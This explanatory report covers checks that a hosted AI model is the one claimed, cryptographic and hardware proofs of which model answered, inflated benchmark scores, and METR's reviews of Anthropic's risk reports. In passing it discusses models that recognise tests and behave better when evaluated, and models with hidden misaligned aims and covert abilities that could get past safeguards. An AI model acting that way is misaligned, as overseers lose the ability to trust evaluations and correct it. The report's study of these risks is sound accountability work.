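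*AgentProv* examines which tools a model chooses, such as a web search or a calculator, instead of the text it writes. This choice seems to depend more on training than on the surrounding prompt. The test compares how often the served model and the claimed model pick each tool. It detected the substitute in all 630 pairs of models and reduced false accusations to 7 percent when models had hidden prompts. It works only for models that use tools, and telling two known models apart is easier than detecting a substitute that answers one request in ten.

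A false positive rate of 7% is still too high for a public accusation. Suppose that 10 of 1,000 providers substitute models, that all 1,000 add hidden prompts, and that the test catches every substitution. It would also flag about 69 of the 990 providers that don't substitute models, so nearly nine in ten accusations would be false. A flagged provider should get a second, different test before anyone publishes its name. The reseller audit used two methods, which agreed in 40 of 54 comparisons. The case is fairly strong where they agree, but in the other 14 the result depended on which test was used.

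Providers could make the auditor's job easier by cooperating in advance. Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution*, propose that an auditor give each model a secret list of words. A small add-on makes the model more likely to use those words in the summary of its reasoning that many services show to users. The auditor later counts them, and a summary with too few probably came from another model. The check requires no further access to the provider's servers and leaves the answer unmarked. But if separate systems write the answer and the summary, a summary that passes doesn't show which model wrote the answer.

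### From the model's name to its safety tests

Statistical tests of model identity treat differences in hidden prompts and settings as harmless. That is acceptable for a buyer who only wants to know whether the seller runs the right model, but it is a serious omission for safety, because prompts and settings can determine whether a model refuses a dangerous request.

The evaluated model is the exact model and settings on which a published test ran. The served model is what users get, including the settings, prompts and filters that shape its answers. The two can differ from the start, as with the special version of Llama 4 that Meta entered on a public leaderboard. More often, the difference develops as the provider updates its service.

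*The Model You Evaluated Is Not the Model Being Served*, a paper for the 2026 ICML machine-learning conference, examines whether outsiders can link the model a provider serves to the one it tested. It covers the public documents of 13 providers, seven that develop models and six that host them. No provider met all three of the paper's requirements: identifying the version it tested, returning a version identifier with each answer, and explaining which changes lead it to repeat its tests or limit its earlier safety claims.

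The review assesses documents, so a provider could fail it while serving exactly the model it tested. The review therefore also includes direct probes of some services. Behaviour varied between hosts of the same DeepSeek V3 model, between languages within one service, and over 30 days of repeated questions. The review also examines answers that steer a user away from a dangerous subject without refusing outright. The probes could not show whether the model, a filter or something else caused the differences, because no public information links a service to a particular tested version.

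*Silent Updates* (2026) found that seven of nine providers published numerical safety measures, six compared successive versions, and six documented substantial retesting for major releases. But providers do not offer a way to tie those results to the model they serve today. For example, Google offers a name for its Gemini models that "always points to the latest stable model". Developers who use such a name get improvements automatically, but the same name in a safety report can refer to a different model a few months later.

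Even a dated version number may not be enough to show that the model served is the one tested. *The name is not the model* compared Gemini 3.1 Pro preview's answers to the same 100 harmful requests, sent at the same time directly to Google and through OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many providers. A panel of 11 other AI models graded the answers. By the median grade, the model complied harmfully with 12 percent of the requests sent directly to Google and 57 percent of those sent through OpenRouter.

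Both routes used the same model name, visible instructions and settings. The author later compared two routes through OpenRouter, which labelled them as different Google services. Both returned the same version string, but one complied with about 27 percent of requests and the other with only a few percent. Google's optional safety filters did not explain the gap, since the direct service refused about as often with them turned off.

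The behaviour also changed over time. In five runs over twelve days under one dated version string, OpenRouter's model accepted 57, 57, 35, 39 and 19 percent of requests. Each run asked each question only once, with randomness on, and 36 individual decisions changed between the first two runs although the total stayed the same. It is therefore uncertain exactly how the acceptance rate changed from run to run, but a fall from 57 to 19 percent is too large to be due to chance alone. Outsiders don't know whether someone updated the weights, changed a hidden prompt or sent the requests to different servers.

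The experiment shows that two people can test "the same" model in the same week, reach opposite conclusions about its safety, and both be right about the system they tested. It doesn't show that Google or OpenRouter deceived anyone. It used one model and one set of 100 prompts, with instructions designed to push the model towards compliance, so the percentages are weak evidence about ordinary use.

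A provider cannot assume that old test results apply to an updated model, even if the update seems minor. *Hair-Trigger Alignment*, another ICML paper, proves that testing only a model's answers cannot guarantee that it will still behave as intended after an update. Two models may answer every test question identically and then behave very differently after the same further training. After an update, a provider therefore needs to retest the model or explain why the change could not affect the earlier safety results.

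### Secure hardware

Attestation would replace the provider's unverified claim with a signed statement, produced by hardware or cryptography, that a particular program or model ran. The hardware version uses a trusted execution environment, an area of a processor that the server's owner cannot read or alter. Nvidia builds this into recent GPUs.

When the model starts, the hardware computes a hash of the software and weights it has loaded. A hash is a short string that changes if even one bit of the file changes. The hardware signs the hash with a key that traces back to the chip's manufacturer, and the user compares it with the hash of the model the provider advertised. A compressed copy or an older version would have a different hash, so this test distinguishes models much more precisely than any comparison of writing style.

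The protection adds modest computing overhead. Cai and colleagues ran a small Llama model on one GPU with and without it. With 64 simultaneous requests, throughput fell by about 3 percent and the first word took 16 percent longer to appear. Throughput fell by 15 percent with one request at a time, but a busy provider seldom handles requests singly. These figures may not hold for large models spread over many GPUs.

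The user no longer has to trust the provider to name the model honestly, but must trust the chip's manufacturer. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) lists what could go wrong: someone steals the manufacturer's signing keys, the chip's built-in software has a flaw, or an attacker extracts secrets by measuring the chip from outside. The GPU scheme also leaves out providers that run models on other chips, such as Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium.

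A hash is useful only if someone trustworthy has linked it to the right model. Anyone can compute the hash of a model with public weights. If the weights are secret, users would have to rely on the developer, or on an outside evaluator who tested the model and recorded its hash. Users also need to inspect the software around the model, because they learn little from a hash of code they haven't seen. Many providers keep that code secret.

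Anthropic's *Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines*, written with the security firm Pattern Labs, describes a way to use secure hardware to keep users' data and the model's weights from leaking. Servers receive the key to encrypted data only after proving, with a signed statement, that they run approved software. The same method could show users which model is running, but only if the provider chose to share the signed statement with outsiders.

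### Cryptographic proofs and FlashProve

A cryptographic proof does not require trusting the chip. The provider first publishes a commitment to the model, a short value that fixes the weights without revealing them. For each answer, it generates a proof that the committed model produces that answer to that request. Anyone can check the proof on an ordinary computer without seeing the weights.

Checking can be much cheaper than repeating the calculation because the verifier tests it at random points. Language models spend most of their effort multiplying large tables of numbers. Suppose a provider claims that C is the product of tables A and B. The verifier picks a random list of numbers r after the provider has committed to C, and compares A(Br) with Cr. Take

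A = [1 2; 3 4], B = [2 0; 1 2]

Suppose the correct product of tables A and B is [4 4; 10 8], but the provider claims it is C = [4 4; 10 9]. With a random r = (1, 5), the verifier gets A(Br) = (24, 50) and Cr = (24, 55). The results differ, so the claimed product is wrong. For tables with 1,000 rows and columns, ordinary multiplication takes a billion steps, while this check takes about three million. If r is drawn from a large enough range, a wrong product almost never passes. Proof systems for language models apply related random checks to the whole calculation and use further techniques to keep the weights secret.

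*Progress on provable inference for large language models* (Anthropic, November 2026) introduced FlashProve, a system of this kind that Anthropic's Frontier Red Team built with researchers from EPFL, MIT and the company StarkWare. Anthropic says users might need it because a routing service could secretly swap in another model to save money, or an attacker could tamper with the answer on its way to the user. It also suggests that such proofs could help verify compliance with rules on the pace of AI development.

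The team tested FlashProve on Llama 4 Maverick, Meta's model with 400 billion parameters, about 17 billion of which are active for each token. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, gives the main figures. One GPU proves about 110 tokens a second, so a request of 1,024 tokens takes roughly nine seconds. The proof is about 19 megabytes and takes 17 to 21 seconds to check. The provider spends 39 minutes preparing the commitment, which then covers about 16 million requests.

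Proving takes about 72 times as much GPU time as running the model normally, and up to 94 times under heavy load. Song notes that the baseline is the fast pass in which a model reads existing text. Writing new text takes longer, so the ratio for a full answer is probably lower. Proving every answer from a popular service would still take far too much GPU time.

A provider could instead prove a random sample of its answers, chosen after it has committed to them. If it substitutes a cheaper model on 10 percent of requests, a sample of 50 has a 99.5 percent chance of including at least one answer it cannot prove. If it substitutes on 1 percent, the chance is about 40 percent, and raising it to 95 percent takes a sample of 300. Proving one request in a hundred would add about 70 percent to computing costs by Anthropic's measure, but a large provider could prove a much smaller share and still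 cover hundreds of answers.

FlashProve is a prototype, which Constantin (2026) reports under the label "intermediate progress" in *Anthropic's FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you*. Its users have to trust the mathematics and the code, but not the provider or the chip. Anthropic's team proved properties of the protocol in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof, and also wrote a second verifier in Lean. According to Pogorelec, however, the team does not promise that the paper, the Lean protocol and the working code all describe the same system, so someone still has to compare them by hand.

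The model FlashProve proves also differs from the models that providers normally run. *Sable* (2026), which presents a competing proof system, points out that Anthropic's team used a compressed version of Llama 4 released by a third party. FlashProve also calculates in whole numbers, while most services use floating-point numbers and round them as they go. According to Song, the two calculations can diverge over a long text or when two words are almost equally likely. An honest provider could then serve an answer it cannot prove.

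Song, an independent researcher with no part in Anthropic's project, proposes leaving the normal service unchanged and checking random pieces of its calculation, allowing for rounding differences. This gives a looser guarantee: at the default settings, a provider could skip almost half of the computing and still pass. Song argues that realistic cheating would be easier to detect, because switching to a cheaper model makes nearly every piece wrong. Lowering the share a provider could skip to 10 percent raises the number of checks from 315 to 2,073 and multiplies the work of proving by about 6.6. A proof for a model with only 0.6 billion parameters already took about 450 seconds of GPU time in a mode with just 153 checks, so the method is some way from use on a leading commercial model.

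Proofs would be most useful for connecting a safety report to the model in service. An outside evaluator could demand proofs while testing a model and publish the commitment with the results. Users who later received proofs for the same commitment would know they had the tested model, even if its weights were secret. The commitment would have to include the system prompt, as Song's design does, and any filters, because proofs covering only the weights would not reveal a change in either. FlashProve has so far proved answers only from a model whose weights anyone can download, and Anthropic does not attach such proofs to Claude's answers.

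A valid proof of this kind does not show whether the model is safe. If a model gives someone instructions for building a weapon, the proof can still correctly show that the model wrote them. Even if the served model is certainly the one the evaluators tested, it may have behaved better in the tests because it detected that it was being tested.

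## Benchmark scores that providers publish

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. Providers publish benchmark scores with almost every new model, and third parties produce few of the scores. *The novelty exposed* (2026) examined 40 technical reports on models with public weights and found that only eight included any third-party evaluation. Twenty-two took some or all of the scores for rival models from other reports, so a single table may mix results from different test conditions.

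A provider chooses the test conditions and can use them to raise its score considerably without publishing a false number.

### Choices that move a score

The simplest scoring choice is the number of attempts the model gets at each problem. Suppose a model solves a problem with probability 0.3 on each attempt. It fails four independent attempts in a row with probability 0.7⁴ = 0.24, so it solves the problem at least once with probability 0.76. On a benchmark of such problems, a provider that counts any success in four attempts would report about 76 percent, and one that averages the attempts would report about 30 percent. Both scores would be correct, but the higher one is relevant only to a customer who can tell which of the four answers is right.

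Computing power and tools can matter even more. Most providers let users set a model's reasoning effort, which controls how much computing it spends before it answers. Testers also surround the model with a harness (or scaffold), software that gives it tools and determines what it can remember. In September 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3, a set of games whose rules the player has to discover. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives these scores for the same model:

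| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Harness using OpenAI's memory features |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |

In the standard harness, the model keeps only the notes it writes down. The other harness also preserves its hidden reasoning between requests and compresses long conversations. OpenAI announced a score of 99.9 percent. *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (Forlini, 2026) reports that an earlier draft of the announcement gave 98.6 percent. The final version carried the disclaimer "Evaluation scores are the maximum at any effort". The two figures match ARC Prize's results at maximum and high effort, so OpenAI probably just switched to the higher one. That switch raised the score by 1.3 points, while the choice of harness raised it by 37.

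OpenAI has a reasonable case for its harness. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that the same memory features tripled an earlier model's score. Developers who buy access from OpenAI can use these features. The standard harness is better for comparing companies, since every model gets the same treatment. ARC Prize now publishes both results.

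Some choices that look suspicious make little difference to scores. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 repairs to real software, OpenAI ran 477 tasks and Anthropic at one point ran 489, because the rest did not work on their systems. The research institute Epoch AI leaves out 16 tasks for the same reason, and its *SWE-bench Verified* estimates that leaving them out would change one model's score by 0.1 points. Anthropic has also switched between averaging 5 and 25 attempts, according to *Toward a better evaluations ecosystem*, an essay by the person who wrote OpenAI's later critique of this benchmark. Averaging more attempts makes a score more precise but does not raise it on average.

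Choosing which result to publish does raise it. A provider may try many prompts and settings, then report the best score on the same questions it used to choose them. Part of that score is luck. *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (2026) finds that the excess grows roughly as

σ √(2 ln H) / √M

where H is the number of configurations tried, M the number of test questions and σ the spread of scores on a single question. With 20 configurations, 200 questions and a σ of 0.5, the formula gives about 9 percentage points. The real figure would usually be lower, because configurations of one model tend to get the same questions right. In an experiment with two equally good systems, the one with more configurations to choose from came out ahead 71 to 88 percent of the time. Scoring the chosen configuration on fresh questions removed nearly all of the bias.

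Providers may publish flattering scores without meaning to mislead. *One prompt is not enough* (2026) looked at embedding models, which turn text into numbers for uses such as search, and found that most published scores were above the median score across a range of plausible prompts. A developer may simply report the score from the prompt that worked best during development.

Outsiders seldom see the results that a provider discards. They saw some of Astra's because the Internet Archive saved several copies of the announcement on 3 September. Forlini found that Astra's reported hallucination rate, or how often it makes things up, went from 4.2 percent to 2 percent and later back to 4.2. The score OpenAI gave for Anthropic's Fable 5.1 on a mathematics test went from 87.8 percent to 78 and then to 83. Some other changes favoured Anthropic. OpenAI said it had made fixes so that the numbers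 would be its best estimates. Two Stanford researchers pointed out that OpenAI's technical document doesn't give the number of questions in the hallucination test, so readers cannot judge whether a change from 4.2 to 2 percent is more than chance.

A model's training data may include the test questions or their answers, a problem known as contamination. The model can then score well by reproducing memorized answers to questions it could not otherwise solve.

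### Llama 4: a leaderboard entry that users could not download

Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard run by LMArena, relies on human votes. Visitors type in a request, see answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. LMArena converts the votes into scores, on a scale where a model that leads another by d points should win a share of

1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

of their contests. A lead of 100 points therefore means winning about 64 percent.

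Meta released Llama 4 Maverick on 5 April 2025 and advertised a score of 1417 on this leaderboard. *The Llama 4 Herd* (2026) notes that the score belonged to an "experimental chat" version, not the one Meta released. LMArena responded within days by publishing more than 2,000 of the contests. The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025) reports that the experimental version wrote longer answers with more formatting and many emoticons. According to Techedt's *Meta's plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings*, the downloadable version ranked 32nd when LMArena tested it, behind models that had been out for months.

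Meta had labelled the entry "experimental", and heise's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* notes that the leaderboard did not specifically forbid customised versions. LMArena said that Meta "should have made it clearer" that it had tuned the model to please human voters, and changed its rules. Meta denied inflating its results, but Forlini reports that Yann LeCun, its former chief AI scientist, later said the company had "fudged" them. Even if the score was genuine, the launch announcement used it to promote a different model from the one tested.

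### Private testing and the "Leaderboard Illusion"

Three weeks later, *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) argued that the problem went beyond one entry. It studied 2 million Arena contests and found that some companies had tested many unreleased versions of their models under false names. Meta had tested 27 in the run-up to Llama 4, and Google had tested 10 in the first three months of 2025. A company could release the version that did best and leave the other scores unpublished.

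Even identical models get different scores, because each score depends on a limited number of votes. Singh and colleagues entered two identical copies of a small model without telling LMArena. One scored 1052 and the other 1069, and four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097. A company that can enter several models and pick the highest score has an advantage over one that enters only one model.

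LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* disputed much of this. It said its policy on testing unreleased models had been public since March 2024 and that any company could use it. It also pointed out that the margins of error for the two identical copies overlapped. They did, but picking the best of several scores inflates the result because scores vary within their margins of error.

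LMArena's objection to the size of the effect is stronger. Singh and colleagues gave inconsistent results for their simulation, reporting a gain of about 100 points from 10 versions in one place and about 50 points from 20 versions in another. *Feedback on Figure 7*, a technical reply, objects that the researchers chose the width of the bell curve from which the simulation drew scores, and that this width determined the result. LMArena's own simulation found a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes, enough to win about 52 percent of contests against an otherwise equal model. The gain also shrinks as new votes come in after release.

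The real gain from luck is probably closer to LMArena's figure. The two identical copies each had a margin of error of about 20 points either way. If those are the usual 95 percent margins, the best of 27 identical versions would start out with a score about 20 points too high, which later votes would correct.

LMArena simulated identical versions, but companies test versions that differ. If a company tries 27 styles of answer and keeps the one voters like best, that version will keep its lead when new votes come in. LMArena regards this as a real improvement and says that "a good benchmark should help people find the best model". But a model can improve at winning votes without being the best one for a particular customer. The experimental Llama 4 won votes too, and a customer who needs accurate short answers might reasonably have preferred another model.

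The developer and blogger Willison thought the reply missed the main point, because the unpublished scores would help people judge how well a company builds models. Singh and colleagues wanted LMArena to publish every score and limit the number of private versions. For companies that had tested more than 10 versions at once, LMArena instead promised to mark scores as provisional until 2,000 new votes had come in. This deals with lucky scores but leaves the other versions' scores unpublished. Both sides had a stake in the dispute, since several of the researchers worked at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard, and LMArena was defending its own product.

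### o3 and FrontierMath: 25 percent or 10 percent

In December 2024, OpenAI announced that o3 had solved over 25 percent of FrontierMath, when no other model had solved more than 2 percent. Mark Chen, the company's research chief, said the result came from "aggressive test-time compute settings", meaning the model used a lot of computing on each problem. On 18 April 2025, two days after OpenAI released o3, Epoch AI published its own result of about 10 percent.

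OpenAI had also published a lower score in December that matched Epoch AI's, according to BusinessGhana's *OpenAI's o3 AI model scores lower*. Most people remembered the higher score. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* suggests that OpenAI's higher score may have come from a better harness, more computing power, or a different set of problems. OpenAI used an older set of 180 problems, while Epoch AI used a newer set of 290.

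The different problems probably don't fully explain the lower score, assuming nearly all the old problems were still in the newer set. The December model solved about a quarter of 180 problems, or 45, while the released model solved about a tenth of 290, or 29.

The models were also different. ARC Prize, which had tested the December version on its own benchmark, said every released version of o3 used less computing power than the one it had tested. An OpenAI employee explained that the company had optimised the released model for speed and everyday use. Anyone who bought o3 because of the 25 percent score therefore got a different model from the one that earned it. The published results do not show how much each difference affected the score.

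Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* explains that OpenAI commissioned and owned 300 of the benchmark's problems. OpenAI also had the solutions, except those to a set of 50 problems that Epoch AI was still finalising a month after the o3 announcement. The contract barred Epoch AI from revealing OpenAI's involvement without permission, which it received only shortly before that announcement. Many of the mathematicians who wrote problems did not know that an AI company was paying for them. Epoch AI acknowledged that it should have been more open.

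Access meant OpenAI could have trained o3 on the answers, but it is not evidence that it did. The released model's score of 10 percent is some evidence against this, since a model trained on the solutions should have done better. The score is weaker evidence about the December model. The 50 withheld solutions allow a better test in future, because a model that does much worse on those problems than on equally hard ones from the rest of the benchmark was probably trained on the other solutions.

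Epoch AI was also checking a company that had funded its benchmark, much as Gujarat's auditors checked factories that paid them. It published the unflattering result anyway, but readers should still know who paid for an evaluation. When xAI paid for an evaluation of its Grok 4 model, Epoch AI disclosed the payment and said it would publish the results whatever they were.

### How large the gaps are

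Several organisations now rerun providers' tests. Epoch AI evaluates leading models on a range of benchmarks and publishes its methods. Willison (2026) notes in *SWE-bench February 2026 leaderboard update* that the benchmark's maintainers ran many current models themselves that month.

The broadest comparison is *Close, But How Close?* (2026), by Sam Donahue, a fellow of the AI safety research programme SPAR. It matched 194 scores that providers published with independent scores for the same model and benchmark. The providers' scores were 5.0 percentage points higher on average (95 percent confidence interval, 3.5 to 6.6). The gap did not differ significantly between American and Chinese companies.

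The direction of the average gap is more believable than its size, which is less certain than that interval suggests. Only 15 benchmarks had enough data, and Donahue used an AI model to decide which entries matched. An internal audit found 27 problems with the method, including a bias in which model versions it selected. The project's methodology page, SPAR's *How We Built This*, also describes a gap of 0.2 points as typical, which is hard to reconcile with an average of 5.

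On one well-known test, providers' scores have mostly held up. GPQA Diamond consists of 198 difficult multiple-choice questions in science. Epoch AI compared its own results with those published by leading developers:

| Model | Provider's score | Epoch AI's score | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 85.7 | 84.5 | +1.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 74.9 | 73.2 | +1.7 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 71.5 | 71.7 | −0.2 |
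| Llama 4 Maverick | 69.8 | 67.0 | +2.8 |
| Grok 4 | 87.5 | 87.0 | +0.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 86.4 | 84.8 | +1.6 |
| Qwen 3 | 71.1 | 70.7 | +0.4 |

None of these differences is statistically significant. The test could easily have missed a gap of 4 or 5 points for a single model, but the average gap across all seven is only about 1 point. Even Llama 4's score roughly held up here, so one misleading result doesn't mean all of a company's numbers are wrong. Larger gaps have occurred on the same test. Anthropic reported 65 percent for a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet in October 2024, while Epoch AI measured about 55 percent over 16 runs and attributed the difference to settings.

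Testers have many more decisions to make when a model works with tools than when it answers multiple-choice questions, and the gaps between scores can be larger. Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* reports that changing the harness moved scores on SWE-bench Verified by up to 11 percent for GPT-5 and up to 15 percent for Kimi K2 Thinking, a Chinese model. According to gu-log's blog post *Epoch AI Re-Ran SWE-bench Verified* (2026), GPT-5.1 scored 68 percent in Epoch AI's harness in early 2026, while OpenAI had published a score of 76.3 percent.

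Sometimes the independent score is wrong. Epoch AI's scores rose significantly when it upgraded its harness in February 2026, though the models had not changed. In another evaluation, it had to mark 10 of 290 answers from Gemini 3 Pro as wrong because Google's service kept returning errors, which could have lowered the model's score by up to 3 points. Outside testers also often use simple, uniform settings, while providers know how to get the best results from their own models. A 5-point gap between a provider's score and an independent one is therefore weak evidence of dishonesty. The gap is still useful to a buyer, who may not be able to reproduce the provider's settings either.

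### When the test itself is faulty

SWE-bench Verified had flaws that rerunning it would not have exposed. OpenAI created this version of the benchmark in August 2024 by having software engineers check each problem, and it became a standard measure of programming ability. In February 2026 the company stopped reporting scores on it. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that o3 had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious flaws in 59.4 percent, or about 82. Many of the automatic tests rejected correct repairs, for example because the model had not used a function name that the instructions never mentioned.

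Those 82 problems make up about 16 percent of the benchmark, so a model that failed all of them could score at most about 84 percent. The best published score was already 80.9 percent. Yet GPT-5.2 had solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one of them, its written reasoning included details from the software's later release notes. OpenAI then had another model question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about the tasks. All three reproduced parts of some official solutions or problem descriptions. Claude reproduced a programmer's comment word for word, and Gemini produced details of one task from little more than its identification number.

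OpenAI has an interest in which benchmarks people use, but this finding is more credible because it also undermined the company's own past scores. Flawed tests lower a model's score and contamination raises it, so readers can't correct a published score by adding or subtracting a few points.

OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, but later withdrew the recommendation. The best score on it had risen from 23.3 to 80.3 percent in eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30 percent of its tasks are broken too. Some tests were so lenient that incomplete repairs passed. If only 70 percent of the tasks are sound, at least 10 points of the 80.3 must have come from broken ones.

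FrontierMath also had errors. In June 2026 Epoch AI released a new version that addressed errors in 42 percent of the problems, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*. OpenAI's and Epoch AI's scores for o3 both came from the old version. By September, GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6 percent on the hardest part of the corrected test.

Rerunning a benchmark can confirm that a model gets a given score under stated conditions, but not that the score means what the provider says it means. A model that has memorized a solution will reproduce it for any tester, and a faulty test will reject the same correct answer every time. Solving four out of five problems on SWE-bench Verified was a reproducible result, but it did not show that a model could do four fifths of the repairs a programmer faces. These errors can also affect safety decisions, because OpenAI and other developers use test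 results to judge how dangerous a model might be.

New, unpublished problems would reduce contamination, and OpenAI now favours tests that experts write in private. But outsiders cannot check the score or the test if the developer keeps the questions to itself. *Toward a better evaluations ecosystem* proposes that companies give their private tests to independent organisations, which would run them on every company's models before release and publish the results. They would run each model in a standard harness and, if the company wished, in the company's own harness too. They would still have to confirm that the model they received was the one the company later sold.

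## Anthropic's risk reports and METR's reviews of them

In its risk reports, Anthropic argues that its models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe. Outsiders cannot rerun these reports as they could a benchmark on a model they have access to, because the argument rests on tests, staff surveys, monitoring inside the company and a good deal of judgement, and much of the evidence is confidential. Since 2025 Anthropic has let METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a non-profit in Berkeley, California, review several of the reports. In the reviews it published between May and November 2026, METR agreed that the risk was low, but did not always think Anthropic had shown it.

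### What a risk report argues

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, considers three dangers. A model could be misaligned, meaning it acts on aims its developers did not intend. It could speed up research and development (R&D) so much that the pace itself becomes dangerous. Or it could help someone make chemical or biological weapons.

The argument about misalignment has eight main claims. Anthropic first argues that its models are unlikely to have strong abilities to act covertly. It then argues that the faults it knows about should do little harm, and that a severe fault it doesn't know about is very unlikely to affect everything a model does. It also claims that safeguards would probably stop much of the remaining harm, and that it has considered enough of the ways a disaster could happen. Anthropic supports some of these claims with further ones. For example, it cites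 its experience with earlier models as a reason to think that the current ones have no such hidden fault.

Most of these claims are graded in words such as "unlikely" or "somewhat likely", and small disagreements about the grades can produce a large disagreement about the overall risk. Suppose a model has a 5 percent chance of a serious hidden fault, a 10 percent chance of being able to act on it unnoticed, and a 20 percent chance of getting past the safeguards if it tries. The risk is then 0.05 × 0.1 × 0.2, or 0.1 percent. If each estimate is three times too low, the risk is 2.7 percent, 27 times as high. Two careful people could easily differ by a factor of three on questions like these.

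One mistake can also affect several claims at once. Anthropic acknowledges as a limitation of the report that its models may recognise tests more often than it believes, which would make both the tests for hidden faults and the tests of covert ability less reliable. Outsiders can run some tests on the models Anthropic sells, but the August report also covers models it had not released. Anthropic included Claude's review of the misalignment argument, but this review is not independent because Claude is Anthropic's own model.

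A reviewer that doesn't repeat all of the company's work can still assess whether the evidence supports each claim, compare the public summary with the confidential material behind it, and look for evidence the company left out.

### The February report and a survey of 16 employees

The series began with a pilot report, in which Anthropic argued that the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 was very low but not negligible. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) examined that argument. Anthropic showed METR both the redacted and the unredacted drafts. METR warned that its methods would not be reliable if a developer tried to game the review. In March 2026, METR (2026) reviewed a similar report on the newer Claude Opus 4.6, again with access to the unredacted text.

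METR's next review, *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (May 2026), gives the most detail about how Anthropic reached a conclusion. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that the risk of a catastrophe from Opus 4.6 automating R&D was very low. Most of the company's tests of this ability were no longer informative because the models did too well on them. The review explains that Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees instead.

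The crucial question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level Anthropic researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it. The lowest available answer was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". Employees would have chosen it whether they put the chance at 1 percent or 45 percent, so even a unanimous result could not show that the chance was very low.

Five of the 16 employees initially gave some other answer. Anthropic asked them what they meant, and reported that they had been thinking of an easier or different threshold or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. Its risk report then stated, "None of the participants believed Claude Opus 4.6 meets the threshold as defined." But one of the five never directly answered the question, even after the follow-up. METR said the company had counted a missing response as a negative one.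 An accurate summary would have said that 15 people thought the chance was below 50 percent and one had not answered.

One answer out of 16 makes little difference to the result. The follow-up is more troubling, because Anthropic contacted only the five employees whose answers implied a higher risk. Some of the other 11 might also have misread the question or changed their minds, and might have revised their answers toward higher risk if asked. Rechecking only the unwelcome answers tends to bias the result toward lower risk, even if everyone involved is sincere. METR rated this as a minor issue because it had no reason to think that Anthropic had pressed the five employees hard, but it had seen only summaries of the conversations.

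The survey's wording may have pushed answers in the same direction. The introduction described the survey to employees as one of the main inputs for "ruling out or in" a higher safety level, and the key question was in a table about abilities "we don't expect to see in the next 3 months". Based on its own experiments on programmers' productivity, METR also doubted that people can accurately judge how much AI affects their work.

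METR's other main objection was to how Anthropic got from the survey to its conclusion. Anthropic had argued that Opus 4.6 could not fully automate AI research, and that this was enough to consider the risk low. METR agreed with the first claim but marked the second "uncertain", because AI progress could accelerate enormously without full automation if models did all the programming, ran the experiments and analysed the results while people only chose the direction.

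METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low. Its own tests suggested that Opus 4.6 could not do this kind of research, and the model had been in public use for months without credible reports that it had automated any dangerous field of science. With only the evidence in Anthropic's report, METR would probably have disagreed. A company deciding whether to release a new model does not yet have evidence from public use.

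METR's review led to a correction. METR wrote two versions of the review, one about the report as it stood on 27 April and one that allowed for changes it expected Anthropic to make. In the second version, METR dropped its complaint that the report didn't clearly say one employee had not answered the survey, because it expected Anthropic to fix this. METR kept its objections to the survey's design in both versions.

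### The August report: "low" instead of "very low"

In August 2026, Anthropic raised its rating of the risk from misalignment from "very low" to "low", according to the commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). Anthropic kept its rating of the risk from automated R&D at "low", but was less confident in it because its best tests could no longer measure how much the models had improved.

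METR responded to the misalignment section on 20 October with *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers' best guess was that the "low" rating was correct, mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and to its training of the models to behave well. Their main reason becomes less reassuring as models become more capable, whereas effective safeguards can remain useful up to a point.

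They also called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. The second doubt is more serious, because a "low" rating is weak evidence when the method behind it might miss a higher risk.

Jurkovic and colleagues based their review solely on Anthropic's internal version of the risk report and described the review as relatively lightweight. They could judge whether the internal report's argument was good, but had no separate records to check it against. Anthropic could redact any part of the review or veto its publication. It did neither, and Jurkovic and colleagues say that Anthropic's comments led to minor changes but did not alter their conclusions.

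### Eleven weeks inside the company

By then a larger METR project was nearly finished. From 12 August to 29 October, the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), they interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data on test scores, computing power, staffing and the use of AI. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3 times.

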